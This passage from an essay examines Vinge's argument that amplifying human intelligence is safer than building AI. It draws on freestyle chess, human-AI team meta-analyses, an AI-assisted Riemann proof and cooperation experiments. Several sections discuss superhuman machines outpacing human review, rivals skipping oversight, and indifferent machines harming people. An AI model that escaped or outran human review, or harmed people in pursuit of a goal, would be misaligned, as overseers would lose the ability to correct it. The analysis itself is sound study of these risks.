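The first premise also assumes less than it seems to, because people might not have to keep pace forever. In 2010 Vinge said that biological life "doesn't have legs" in this context. He described people and their near-term enhancements as "a form of first-mover", able to keep up with early events. He told Marshall that other materials could probably support much faster and larger minds than biology can, which was why he thought guiding the transition was so valuable. This fits his 1993 avalanche comparison.

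On this reading, people have to keep up with machines only long enough to set a good direction. That is much easier to believe than that they will keep up indefinitely, though it still depends on how well people and machines work together. But the argument then depends more on the third premise, because once people fall behind, they can no longer correct anything, and their safety depends on what the successors want. Temporary control is therefore useful mainly for giving the successors motives that last.

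Vinge also wrote in 2010 that humans might survive without being in the loop. He thought machines might never overcome some of their weaknesses compared with biological life, and that even if they did, they should welcome ordinary humans as an "all-purpose backup" in case of disaster. This gives machines a reason to keep people alive, but the machines would still decide whether to do so.

### Hard and soft takeoff

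The premise about gradual change rests on Vinge's distinction between hard and soft takeoffs. In all his versions, the difference is whether people have time to plan, but he never fixed the boundary. In 2003 he put a hard takeoff at a few hundred hours. In September 2005 he shortened it to perhaps less than 100 hours, "without obvious precursors", and shortened a soft takeoff from decades to years. People might disagree about exactly when a soft takeoff began and ended. By 2018 his hard takeoff could last a few months.

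Vinge suggested in the 2005 talk that a hard takeoff might begin as a side effect of some innocent experiment, as a marketing success that nobody quite intended, or at the climax of an arms race. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about any of these, but he saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff. In an earlier talk to the USENIX computing association in April 2005, Vinge (2005) called a hard takeoff "tailor made for nightmares" and noted that a soft takeoff might leave time to create good feeling with the new entities.

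Most of his friends who discussed the Singularity thought a hard takeoff very unlikely. He told Orban that he found it very scary but not so implausible, for two reasons. The Slammer worm, a malicious program that spread across the Internet in 2003, had by his recollection reached nearly all its accessible targets in about 20 minutes. He also returned to his comparison with evolution, saying that early humans must have seemed incredibly fast to other animals.

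Both reasons give only limited support for a hard takeoff. The worm was a finished program that copied itself, so its speed shows how quickly a new mind might spread but not how quickly anyone could develop one. The rise of humans was fast compared with evolution, but it still took many thousands of years. It suggests that a smarter species would change things faster than we do, but not whether the change would take hours or decades. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reported that Vinge thought the Singularity would probably be a hard takeoff. In the passage it quoted, however, he used the worm and the early humans to argue only that a hard takeoff was possible.

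A hard takeoff would leave amplified people little chance to do what Vinge wanted of them. A hundred hours is just over four days. In that time, someone reading nonstop at an ordinary rate could finish about eight books of a million characters each. A mind running a million times faster than a human's, like Vinge's prisoner, would have the equivalent of more than 11,000 years. Surgeons could not fit implants and train their users in four days, and millions of people could not discuss what to do and agree on it. Without precursors, people would not know when to start.

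People amplified beforehand would have only a slight advantage over everyone else unless they were already nearly as capable as the new machine. In a soft takeoff, they could improve along with the machines, notice mistakes and warn others. Udell (2005), in *Accelerating Change 2005*, similarly summarised Vinge's soft version as gradual enough to give humanity a chance to adjust. How quickly machines improve within the transition also matters, not just how long it lasts. People would have far more chance to affect the outcome if machines spent ten years near human level than if machines became a million times faster in the first week and spent the rest of the decade rebuilding the world.

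A soft takeoff would help almost any safety plan, with or without amplification. The case for amplification would be stronger if amplification made a soft takeoff more likely. Vinge put his three reasons under the heading "Trying for a soft takeoff", which suggests that he thought it might. Yet he admitted that helping researchers keep up might not slow anything down, and he did not explain how else amplification would soften the change. It could even make the change more abrupt, since amplified researchers would presumably be better at building AI.

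He did have a more specific hope for the Internet. He told Think:Act Magazine that if the network and its human users woke up together as a group mind, this could be "the softest of takeoffs". The number of people involved might itself make the change gradual, which would not be true of direct links to individual brains.

### Whether Vinge ever called amplification safer

In five interviews between 2003 and 2018, Vinge never said without qualification that amplification is safer than AI. In Blaschke's *Vernor Vinge* (2003), he mentioned amplification only as the subject of the first story he sold in the United States. In Reason's *Superhuman Imagination* (2007), the interviewer remarked that his books did not seem to guarantee a pleasant Singularity. Vinge agreed, saying "No guarantees", and did not suggest that any route was an exception.

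In 2008 he told Orban that the benefits depended on a slow transition, which would probably give people time to enhance their minds and follow more of what was happening. If some segment of society absorbed the changes and moved away from the rest, he thought its members would probably be more benign than most past elites, but the prospect still unsettled him. In 2018 he called the speed of the transition "perhaps the most dangerous issue", ahead of the question of which route people took.

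The interview with Marshall comes closest to an endorsement. Vinge said that amplification and the Internet "look very attractive to me" and that humans have a lot of potential for moral improvement. He also said that his overall opinion had not changed much, so he probably did not think he was withdrawing his doubts of 1993. But he singled out the Internet, among the routes that involve people, as a plausible soft takeoff. He said the others, including amplification, might be hard or soft, perhaps depending on whether they came about during a military arms race.

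## Whether people working with machines keep pace with machines alone

The premise that amplified people keep pace with machines is easier to test than the rest of the safety argument, because people and computers have worked together on scored tasks for decades. Vinge suggested an early test in 1993, when chess programs could already beat almost all human players. He asked how much work had gone into using these programs to help a person play even better, and he wanted at least some tournaments to admit teams of people and computers. He thought this could encourage research on amplification, as admitting computers had encouraged research on AI.

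### Advanced chess and freestyle chess

I. J. Good's 1965 proposal for human-computer chess teams also included shuffling the pieces' starting positions, which would make memorised openings useless. In his 2003 comments, Vinge added that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, had developed matches between computer-assisted players over the previous few years, but that as far as he knew, general tournaments still did not admit human-computer teams.

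In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Kasparov played the first match of what he called Advanced Chess, in León, Spain. In his New York Review of Books essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he described the aim as "a synthesis of the best of man and machine". He and his opponent, Veselin Topalov, each had a PC running a chess program of their choice. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. With them, the match ended 3–3, and Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. The match could not show whether a person with a computer was stronger than a computer alone, because no computer played alone.

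The freestyle tournaments that began in 2005 did allow that comparison. They took place on Playchess, a server run by the German company ChessBase, and entrants could combine players and machines in any way. Hydra, a chess supercomputer with special hardware, entered in two versions, with 16 and 32 processors. ChessBase reported in *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) that both were eliminated in the main section. When four players were left, ChessBase tentatively concluded in *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) that the most powerful chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer.

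Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three computers to win a freestyle chess tournament against teams that included grandmasters. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their US ratings as 1685 and 1398, which are ordinary for club players, while grandmasters are usually above 2500. According to Stephen and Cramton's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, they won $10,000, and Stephen had a master's degree in statistics and worked with databases.

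Kasparov attributed the amateurs' win to their skill at coaching their computers to look very deeply into positions. In his summary, "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process. The result is encouraging for amplification because most people could learn a process more easily than acquire a grandmaster's talent. But the last rounds of a tournament have few games, so luck may have played a part.

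### When the engines caught up

Two years later, a computer with no human help did much better. The sixth event, in June 2007, had 112 participants from 30 countries. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first in the qualifying stage. It came only sixth in the final. Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, named the winner as Vasik Rajlich, who played with his wife Iweta, an International Master. Rajlich had written Rybka, one of the strongest chess programs of the time.

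In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared play in all eight freestyle events from 2005 to 2008 with play by computers alone. He used Stockfish 4, a stronger program from 2013, to judge the moves. The human-computer teams took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the same moves as Stockfish, but did not quite match the computers on the average size of their mistakes. When Regan added programs from the next five years, the teams kept their lead in matching moves and moved towards a proportional share of the best results on mistakes. Up to 2008, the teams were at least competitive with computers alone, and clearly ahead on one measure.

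The series ended that year, so there is no comparable record of the period in which human help stopped mattering. The main evidence that it stopped is the engines' strength. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, puts their Elo rating at about 3600, compared with about 2850 for the best humans. A player rated D points below an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game, with a draw worth half a point. A gap of 750 points gives about 0.013, or one draw in 38 games. This figure is rough because engines get their ratings mostly by playing one another. Friedel reports one expert's estimate that a world champion with unlimited time could hope for one draw in ten games.

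A weaker partner can still be useful, though. Cramton and Stephen were also far weaker than their computers. A person helps if they are right more often than the machine when they overrule it. In 2005 engines still had weaknesses that people could recognise, and someone with three computers could look longer at positions where the computers disagreed. As the engines' mistakes became rarer and subtler, a person who overruled them probably became more likely to spoil a good move.

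*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reposts a comment by the writer Gwern Branwen about "centaurs", the players' word for human-computer teams. Gwern thought the centaur era had lasted barely a decade in chess, and in the board game Go a year at best, after which a human partner was a liability. Gwern called it irresponsible of Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen to have presented such teams as the future of work. A reader objected that games with limited options and no hidden information are a poor guide to human activity in general. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had made the same generalisation when it suited them, which may be a fair complaint but doesn't answer the objection.

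People may still contribute in correspondence chess. Its international federation does not forbid computers, and players have days to think about a move, so they can decide which lines to explore, with which program and for how long. But top players now draw nearly all their games, which makes it hard to tell whether the person adds anything to the program's play. Correspondence players also have far more time than anyone would have in a fast transition to superhuman intelligence.

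### Experiments on people working with AI

Evidence from outside games answers the reader's objection better than Gwern did. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people and AI did alone and together. The same researchers then built a system of AI agents that finds new studies, extracts their results and updates the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reported the system's results for generative AI only, as of October 26, 2026.

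Both analyses express results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. A positive number means the combination did better.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
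| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

People did better with AI than alone, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among its studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that the losses were disappearing. The 2026 figures show no sign of this, though the two estimates are too uncertain to show that the losses grew.

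In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together beat either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Combinations did worse than the better of the two alone in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). They did better in tasks where people created something, such as text or images (+0.19), but that gain comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

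Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%, better than either alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%, worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people know when to trust themselves over the machine only if they are good at the task.

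This is a problem for the first premise, because amplification is supposed to protect people as machines become better than they are. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Someone who wanted to keep control would choose this arrangement, but it did worst when the machine was stronger. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work. This may be a better way to use both, but people who hand over part of a task give up some control of it.

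*Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks. The study used examples unlike those the AI had learned from, where one might expect people to be most useful.

The experiments may nevertheless underestimate what teams can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) raises the possibility that the losses come partly from the way researchers study collaboration. People need feedback on who was right to learn whose judgement to trust, and freestyle chess players got it after every game. The paper also notes that combining independent human and AI judgements by a statistical method often beats both, though in that case a formula makes the decision and the person only supplies information.

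The 2026 analysis includes only peer-reviewed studies, so it provides little evidence on the newest AI systems. Its AI agents may also have misread papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. Both analyses measure average performance, but Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it can be worth including people who lower the average if they prevent rare, severe mistakes. Preventing such mistakes matters more for safety than average performance does. The 2024 analysis also left out tasks that people and AI can do together but neither can do alone, which is where a partnership would be most valuable.

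### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

Proving the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, may have been such a task. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account at length.

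Alpöge had Claude work with him on combining two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy setting", then guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He said there were tens of examples and gave one. The proof derives from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov about a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov's argument depends on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, and it is hard to find an equivalent among the whole numbers. The ideas from the toy setting led Alpöge and Claude to try imitating multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested that for a sum of length X, the chain should have √X links, a line Alpöge expected to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

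It is hard to say how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. Anthropic had reported in August that Claude tried to resolve the hypothesis and failed, but produced a partial result as a by-product. This suggests that an expert's direction helped, unless Claude had improved by November. On the other hand, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, who contrasted Alpöge's months of guided work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

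Vinge had imagined an amplified person waking up with a proof of this hypothesis that seemed as obvious as balancing a chequebook. Alpöge got the proof without that kind of understanding. He released it as computer code and said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Someone reading ten pages an hour, which is fast for mathematics, for 2,000 hours a year would need twelve and a half years to read that many. Alpöge expects a much simpler version, probably soon, but when he announced the result, even the person who had chosen the direction had not kept up with the machine.

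### One hour of review

The gap could become much wider. In his argument against confinement, Vinge imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers. If such a machine kept working while a person spent one hour reviewing its work, it would get through a million hours of its own time, or about 114 years. A reviewer amplified to work ten times faster would finish in six minutes, but the machine would still have had more than 11 years. To keep the delay to eight hours of machine time, the reviewer would have to be 125,000 times faster than an ordinary person. Given the limit on conscious thought that Zheng and Meister describe, even a tenfold speedup seems optimistic unless other machines do most of the reviewing.

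Vinge gave the million-fold speedup as an illustration, not a forecast. The calculation also assumes that the machine keeps working during the review, but people could require it to wait. Suppose it has to stop for an hour's review after every year's worth of work. The work takes about 32 seconds, so the machine spends 99% of its time waiting. A competitor that skipped the reviews would go about 115 times faster. If the amplified reviewer did the reviews, that advantage would fall to about 12 times.

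Amplification therefore speeds up review, but review remains slow. Whether people would accept being 12 times slower than a rival depends on whether rivals can agree to review their machines too. Vinge did not expect such agreements to hold.

A machine that thinks a million times faster than a person is only weakly superhuman, so a patient reviewer could eventually follow its thoughts. A strongly superhuman mind might have thoughts that an ordinary person could not understand in any amount of time. To follow those, the reviewer would have to become qualitatively more intelligent, not just faster.

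### Setting goals and checking results

People might not need to follow the work at all if they can set the goal and check the result. The Riemann proof shows that this can succeed on a very large scale. Alpöge's code fills 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, and it is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Rubinstein (2026) checked it on computers at the University of Waterloo, as he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. By the day after the announcement, every file had passed Lean's own checker, and a second, independently written checker had accepted all 1,484,729 declarations on which the main theorems depend. The proof used no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

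Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool based on the same AI that had found the proof. This barely weakens the checks, because ordinary software produced the results and he published the scripts so that anyone can repeat them. Understanding the proof takes longer than checking it. His guide to the proof, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not fully prove.

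Mathematics suits this kind of checking unusually well. Before a checker can be useful, someone has to state the goal exactly. Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed for claims of this kind: whether the code compiles, whether it proves the stated theorem, whether it exploits a bug in Lean, and whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one. Computers can do most of the work on the first three, but a person has to judge the last. Mathematicians had long agreed on how to state the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an economic policy to be fair or for a new machine to be safe.

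Checking must also be much easier than doing the work. This is true of a Lean proof, but less often of a medicine, which may take years of trials, or of a plan whose bad effects appear only after people have carried it out. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that AI's ability to solve such problems does not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. If so, machines would outpace people mainly where their work is easiest to check. But counting on that would be risky, because a machine can do a great deal in the world without being able to prove that it was right.

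The person checking a machine's work must also be able to reject it, and must finish before anything irreversible happens. A false proof harms nobody while people examine it, but a machine that trades, negotiates or designs its own successor may have changed the situation by the time someone objects.

Finally, people have to check the AI's work properly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how they go wrong. They accept a bad recommendation because the system seems authoritative, or reject a good one because they don't understand it. They interfere where the AI is better and miss the unfamiliar cases where it fails. They also become less vigilant after a long run of correct answers, so a more reliable machine may get less careful review. The paper warns against keeping a human only "ceremonially" in the loop.

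AI can help with the checking too. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. They could hardly have read so much so quickly alone. Where there is no equivalent of Lean, however, people who use AI to check AI-written work have to trust one model's assessment of another's output.

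### Headroom and first movers

In his 2010 talk, Vinge conceded that the machine side had "a lot more headroom" than the human side, so people would not keep pace for long. He hoped that people would be the first movers.

This hope comes from comparing the Singularity to the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago. Vinge had come to think this was a better precedent than the rise of humans. The Cambrian explosion took millions of years, but he thought the coming era might bring as much variety and change in decades. He considered it a major question whether all possible kinds of mind would come into being or whether the first movers would block some of them. On this view, an early start can matter even for minds that later ones surpass.

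Alpöge's part in the proof fits this description, since he chose the direction while he could still see where it led. How much people can achieve this way depends on how long the early period lasts. Gwern estimates that it lasted about ten years in chess and one in Go. It may be even shorter in mathematics. Williams notes that a language model first solved a somewhat famous open problem exactly six months before Alpöge's announcement.

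Being first also gives people lasting influence only if later machines keep some of what people contributed. This did not happen with playing style in Go. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules and learned entirely by playing against itself, and within weeks it was stronger than every earlier version.

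## Whether amplified people would be humane

An early start helps only if the people who have it use it well. Vinge hoped that successors who had once been human would treat others kindly, but he explained his doubts in more detail.

### Vinge's doubts, 1993 to 2010

In the symposium paper, Vinge admitted that some of the proposals looked a little scary. An unnamed informal reviewer had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution had left people seeing competition "in a deadly light". He thought much of this deadliness might be unnecessary today, when losers copy the winners' tricks and winners take the losers into their enterprises. He wrote that a creature built from scratch "might possibly" be much kinder than one whose "kernel" came from "fang and talon".

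Under this objection, the human ancestry that was the reason to hope amplified people would be kind becomes a reason to fear them. Giving more people access to amplification would not answer the objection, which applies to everyone.

Vinge ended the passage by warning that even an Internet that woke up along with all mankind could look like a nightmare. He cited Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*, in which a group mind has absorbed the people of Earth.

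When Vinge shortened the text and made the reviewer's warning his own, he also cut the sentence about the Internet, which contained the passage's only warning about a route that includes everybody. He may only have wanted to save space. But he later became most hopeful about the Internet route, and people who know only the shorter text will not learn that he once feared it. He made a smaller cut too, removing the word "kernel", the computing term for the core of an operating system, which had suggested that new abilities would run on top of old instincts. Vinge added no comment to the passage in 2003, though the annotated reprint still lists Swanwick's novel as further reading.

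In his September 2005 talk, Vinge credited the evolutionary objection to his friend Mike Gannis. As Vinge paraphrased it, people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in the back of their brains that may be unnecessary and even suicidal in present circumstances, and machines designed from scratch could be much less destructive. Gannis added that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only one person to go first, and patted himself on the chest.

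Vinge called this "a valid gotcha", apart from the joke, and said that any analysis of IA should include the danger. But the joke has a serious side, because if everyone trusts only themselves to go first, people will not agree on who should, and each has a reason to hurry.

By 2010, all that remained of the objection was Vinge's remark about bloody-minded humans, which he applied only to abrupt amplification. He no longer suggested that designed machines might be kinder.

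| Text | Warning about an elite | Evolutionary objection | Waking Internet as a nightmare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symposium paper, 1993 | Credited to a reviewer | Vinge's own | Included |
| Shorter text and annotated reprint | Vinge's own | Vinge's own | Removed |
| Talk, September 2005 | Not stated, but he proposed wide access | Credited to Gannis and called valid | Not mentioned |
| Talk, 2010 | Not mentioned | Applied to abrupt amplification | Not mentioned |

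### What the evolutionary objection assumes

The objection works only if people inherit a deadly attitude to competition and keep it after amplification, and if a mind built from scratch would lack it.

The assumption about inheritance is plausible but one-sided, because people evolved capacities for affection, guilt, fairness and care for children as well as for violence. They may have evolved a readiness to fight to the death, but how they behave also depends heavily on their circumstances. Historians estimate that homicide rates in western Europe fell at least tenfold between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic evolution to explain. Vinge himself describes a change of this kind when he remarks that losers join the winners' enterprises.

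Whether aggression survives amplification depends on the method. A faster workstation or a better network doesn't change its user's motives. David Brin's "neo-neocortex" also leaves the goals to the human, so a vindictive person would be directing a much more powerful mind. A biological method might change temperament along with intellect, for better or worse. Amplified people might also choose to edit their own motives, but the most competitive among them would least want to become less competitive, especially if they thought their rivals would not do the same.

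Greater intelligence could also change how people act on their motives. It might help them see when a fight would do them more harm than good, but it might also help them win fights.

The assumption about machines is the weakest. A designed mind has no ancestors that survived by killing, so it need not have any hatred or love of dominance, but it need not have any sympathy either. Road builders who destroy a meadow full of mice usually have nothing against mice. A machine pursuing a large project could similarly harm people because it needed the land or energy they were using. To be benevolent, it would have to care what happens to people, and removing evolved aggression would not make it care. Somebody would have to build in that concern, which is roughly what the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected the makers of a superintelligence to do.

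Vinge wrote only that a designed creature "might possibly" be more benign, and he paraphrased Gannis as saying only that machines "could" be less destructive. Both claims are compatible with a designed mind being far worse than any human.

History gives people a rough idea of how well and how badly humans behave, including humans with great power. There is no comparable record for designed minds, which could be kinder than any human or wholly indifferent to people. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome might therefore prefer human motives, despite their flaws. That preference is reasonable only if humans with superhuman power, which no one has ever had, would still behave within the familiar range.

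### Machines that are not built from scratch

Today's leading AI models have no animal ancestry, but their developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by people who were angry, boastful or afraid of strangers. Some of the baggage can therefore reach a machine without biological inheritance, so these models are not de novo minds in Vinge's sense.

In *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) had 77 language models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are" or "They are". Nearly all the models given only basic training on text tended to say good things about "we" and bad things about "they", much as people do. So did some of the models with further training. Careful selection of the training text reduced the bias substantially.

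A model that completes "They are" with an insult may only be predicting what a person would write, so the insult does not show that the model has hostile aims. Still, the result weakens the contrast between humans and machines that the objection depends on. It also suggests that developers can remove some of what a model has learned more easily than anyone could remove an instinct from a brain. Models presumably also learn ideas about kindness and fairness from the same training, so they may share some of the advantages of human ancestry as well as its faults.

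Vinge expected the line between designed and evolved minds to blur. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on the Singularity from writers and researchers, and Vinge replied to each. He predicted that if the Singularity was coming, engineers would turn from deterministic programming to biological methods, and that in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems "in animal (or at least biological) terms". He thought people would accept some animal unpredictability even where lives were at stake, as they had with working dogs. He gave Lassie as an example.

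If engineers produce minds by letting many versions compete and keeping the winners, they may recreate the conditions in which animals evolved fangs and talons. The contest would favour aggression if it rewarded disabling rivals, and helpfulness, or at least the appearance of it, if it rewarded helping people. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself, is closer to a mind built from scratch than a language model is, and all it does is try to win.

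### Intelligence and cooperation in repeated games

Experiments can show whether more intelligent people already behave better towards others. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. The payoffs to one player were:

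| Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 48 | 12 |
| Defect | 50 | 25 |

In a single round, defecting earns a player more whatever the partner does. But if both defect, each gets 25 instead of the 48 they would get if both cooperated. The experimenters had each pair play repeatedly, with chance deciding after each round whether the game continued, so players had a reason to protect the relationship.

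Suppose a player defects against a partner who then refuses to cooperate ever again. The player gains 2 points at once and loses 23 in every later round. If p is the chance of another round after each one, the expected number of later rounds is p/(1 − p). Defecting therefore loses points on average when 23p/(1 − p) is more than 2, which is true for any p above 8%. Above that threshold, a selfish player who thinks ahead should cooperate with such a partner.

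The researchers first measured the participants' traits, then formed groups that differed in one trait, such as intelligence, but were otherwise very similar. Participants played only within their own group. Intelligence had a large positive effect on cooperation in the long run. Conscientiousness and agreeableness, the personality trait that includes altruism and trust, also had significant effects, but these faded.

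Proto and colleagues explain the effect of intelligence partly by "goal neglect", in which someone can state a rule but fails to apply it. In an earlier experiment they describe, people watched pairs of letters and numbers and read out any letter on one side. Those with lower intelligence tended to ignore a sign to switch sides. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player with the same weakness might mean to keep cooperating but take the extra 2 points instead. In line with this explanation, intelligence mattered most in games with a conflict between a gain now and a loss later.

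These results partly support the case for amplification. If aggression and cheating often come from failing to think ahead, smarter people should do less of both. Vinge's complaint that evolved deadliness is unnecessary and even suicidal describes this sort of mistake, and intelligence might correct it. But the players were in a game where cooperating benefited them, so the results show that intelligence helps people pursue their long-term interests, not that it makes them care more about others. It may be significant that the effect of agreeableness, which is closer to what Vinge meant by being benign, did not last.

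Some evidence comes from a trust game that Proto and colleagues cite. One player sends money to another, who decides how much to send back, and the game ends there. More intelligent players sent more when they went first. When they went second, they returned more to generous partners and less to ungenerous ones. A purely selfish second player would return nothing, so intelligence in this game went with a stronger habit of repaying kindness. This is more encouraging for people who have something to offer a superhuman mind than for those who have nothing.

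### When the smarter player knows

A later experiment comes closer to the relationship between amplified and ordinary people, because players of different ability played one another. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave participants the Raven test, a set of non-verbal puzzles that measures analytic intelligence. They then played repeated games with either the payoffs above or one of two other sets. In only half of the six versions, players learned roughly how they and their partner had scored.

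When players knew about the difference in intelligence, the more intelligent ones cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma. Their partners more often received 12 points, the payoff for cooperating with someone who defects. The researchers attribute this to distrust, since a player who expects a less able partner to make mistakes has less reason to cooperate. In related work that Lambrecht and colleagues describe, more intelligent players used punishment to discipline less intelligent partners who made few errors, but stopped cooperating with those who made many.

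The other games were versions of the "battle of the sexes", in which both players get nothing unless they coordinate, but each prefers a different way of doing so. In one version, the favoured player got 48 points and the other 25, and the fair solution was to take turns. More intelligent players who knew about the difference in intelligence tried to force the outcome they preferred in this version. When the other player got only 12 points, knowing about the difference in intelligence did not significantly disrupt coordination, and the more intelligent players gave way instead. The researchers suspect that players were less likely to concede to such an unequal result, so there was less point in trying to force it.

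Both results should worry an unamplified person. The more intelligent players cooperated less with people they thought less capable and pressed their advantage when they expected the others to give in, though they were not cruel. In the most unequal game, the other side's willingness to resist apparently restrained them.

Neither experiment can settle how superhuman minds would behave. The participants' intelligence varied only within the ordinary range, and neither experiment made anyone smarter. People who score highly on a puzzle test may also differ from others in upbringing or education, which an implant would not supply. Someone who suddenly became more intelligent might behave quite differently from someone who had grown up that way.

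The games also gave both players the same power to hurt each other. With the payoffs above, a player whose partner stops cooperating loses 23 points a round. Suppose a superhuman player would lose only a tenth of a point a round if an ordinary person stopped cooperating, and could still gain 2 points by cheating. Cooperating would then be in the superhuman player's interest only if the chance of another round were above 95%. If the ordinary person's cooperation were worth nothing, cooperating would never be in the superhuman player's interest, and greater intelligence would make that player more likely to notice this.

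Vinge saw the problem, and in the symposium paper he recalled a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he attributed to I. J. Good, though he could not find the source: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He found the idea wonderful and paradoxical, but most of his friends did not believe it because the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to state. The weaker party cannot return the favour. The rule might make sense for a mind that expects to meet a still greater one, if the greater mind would learn how it had behaved and would care. Vinge kept the rule in the annotated text and wrote that if people could follow it, this might say something about how plausible such kindness is in this universe. The same point applies to designed minds as much as to amplified ones.

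### The elite objection

The warning about a sinister elite does not depend on evolved aggression. A small group with far greater abilities could dominate everyone else out of ordinary selfishness, or because it was confident that it knew best. Even a well-meaning elite would make decisions that other people could not understand or reverse.

In 1993 Vinge wrote that, even before the Singularity, truly productive work was becoming the domain of "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity" as automation took over higher-level jobs. Amplification could make such a group more capable as well as richer. The prospect of one group diverging from the rest still unsettled him in 2008.

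Vinge answered Gannis in 2005 by proposing that people strongly encourage public research on amplification, though he thought governments could not ban secret military research on it. He also wanted as many people as possible to benefit. He said this was "not simply a matter of democracy and freedom", because humanity as a whole was already a greater-than-human source of wisdom that technology could draw on step by step.

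Public research would make it harder for a secret programme to get far ahead and would give outsiders a better idea of what it could do. But the secret programme's staff could read everything the public researchers published without sharing their own work, so the proposal would reduce a secret elite's lead without removing it.

Wide access answers the elite objection more directly, but it is an odd reply to Gannis. If aggression is part of everyone's inheritance, amplifying more people creates a larger number of powerful aggressors. Suppose each amplified person independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being both able and willing to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them is dangerous is about 0.1% with ten amplified people, about 63% with ten thousand, and practically 100% with a million.

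Wide access makes people safer only if the others can stop the dangerous few. A million amplified people can watch one another and combine against an attacker, while ten may have nobody to restrain them except each other. Vinge was right that a crowd has more wisdom than its average member, but if attack is much easier than defence, one member might cause a catastrophe before even a large majority could respond. His proposal therefore depends on a balance between attack and defence that he did not discuss.

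### How fast amplification would spread

Wide access also has to come soon enough. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who contributed to Hanson's 1998 collection, examined whether fast technological growth would leave one small group dominant. He began with the worry that people who adopt a useful technology early gain an advantage that helps them get the next one early too. If growth is exponential and knowledge spreads slowly, the differences between groups should grow exponentially.

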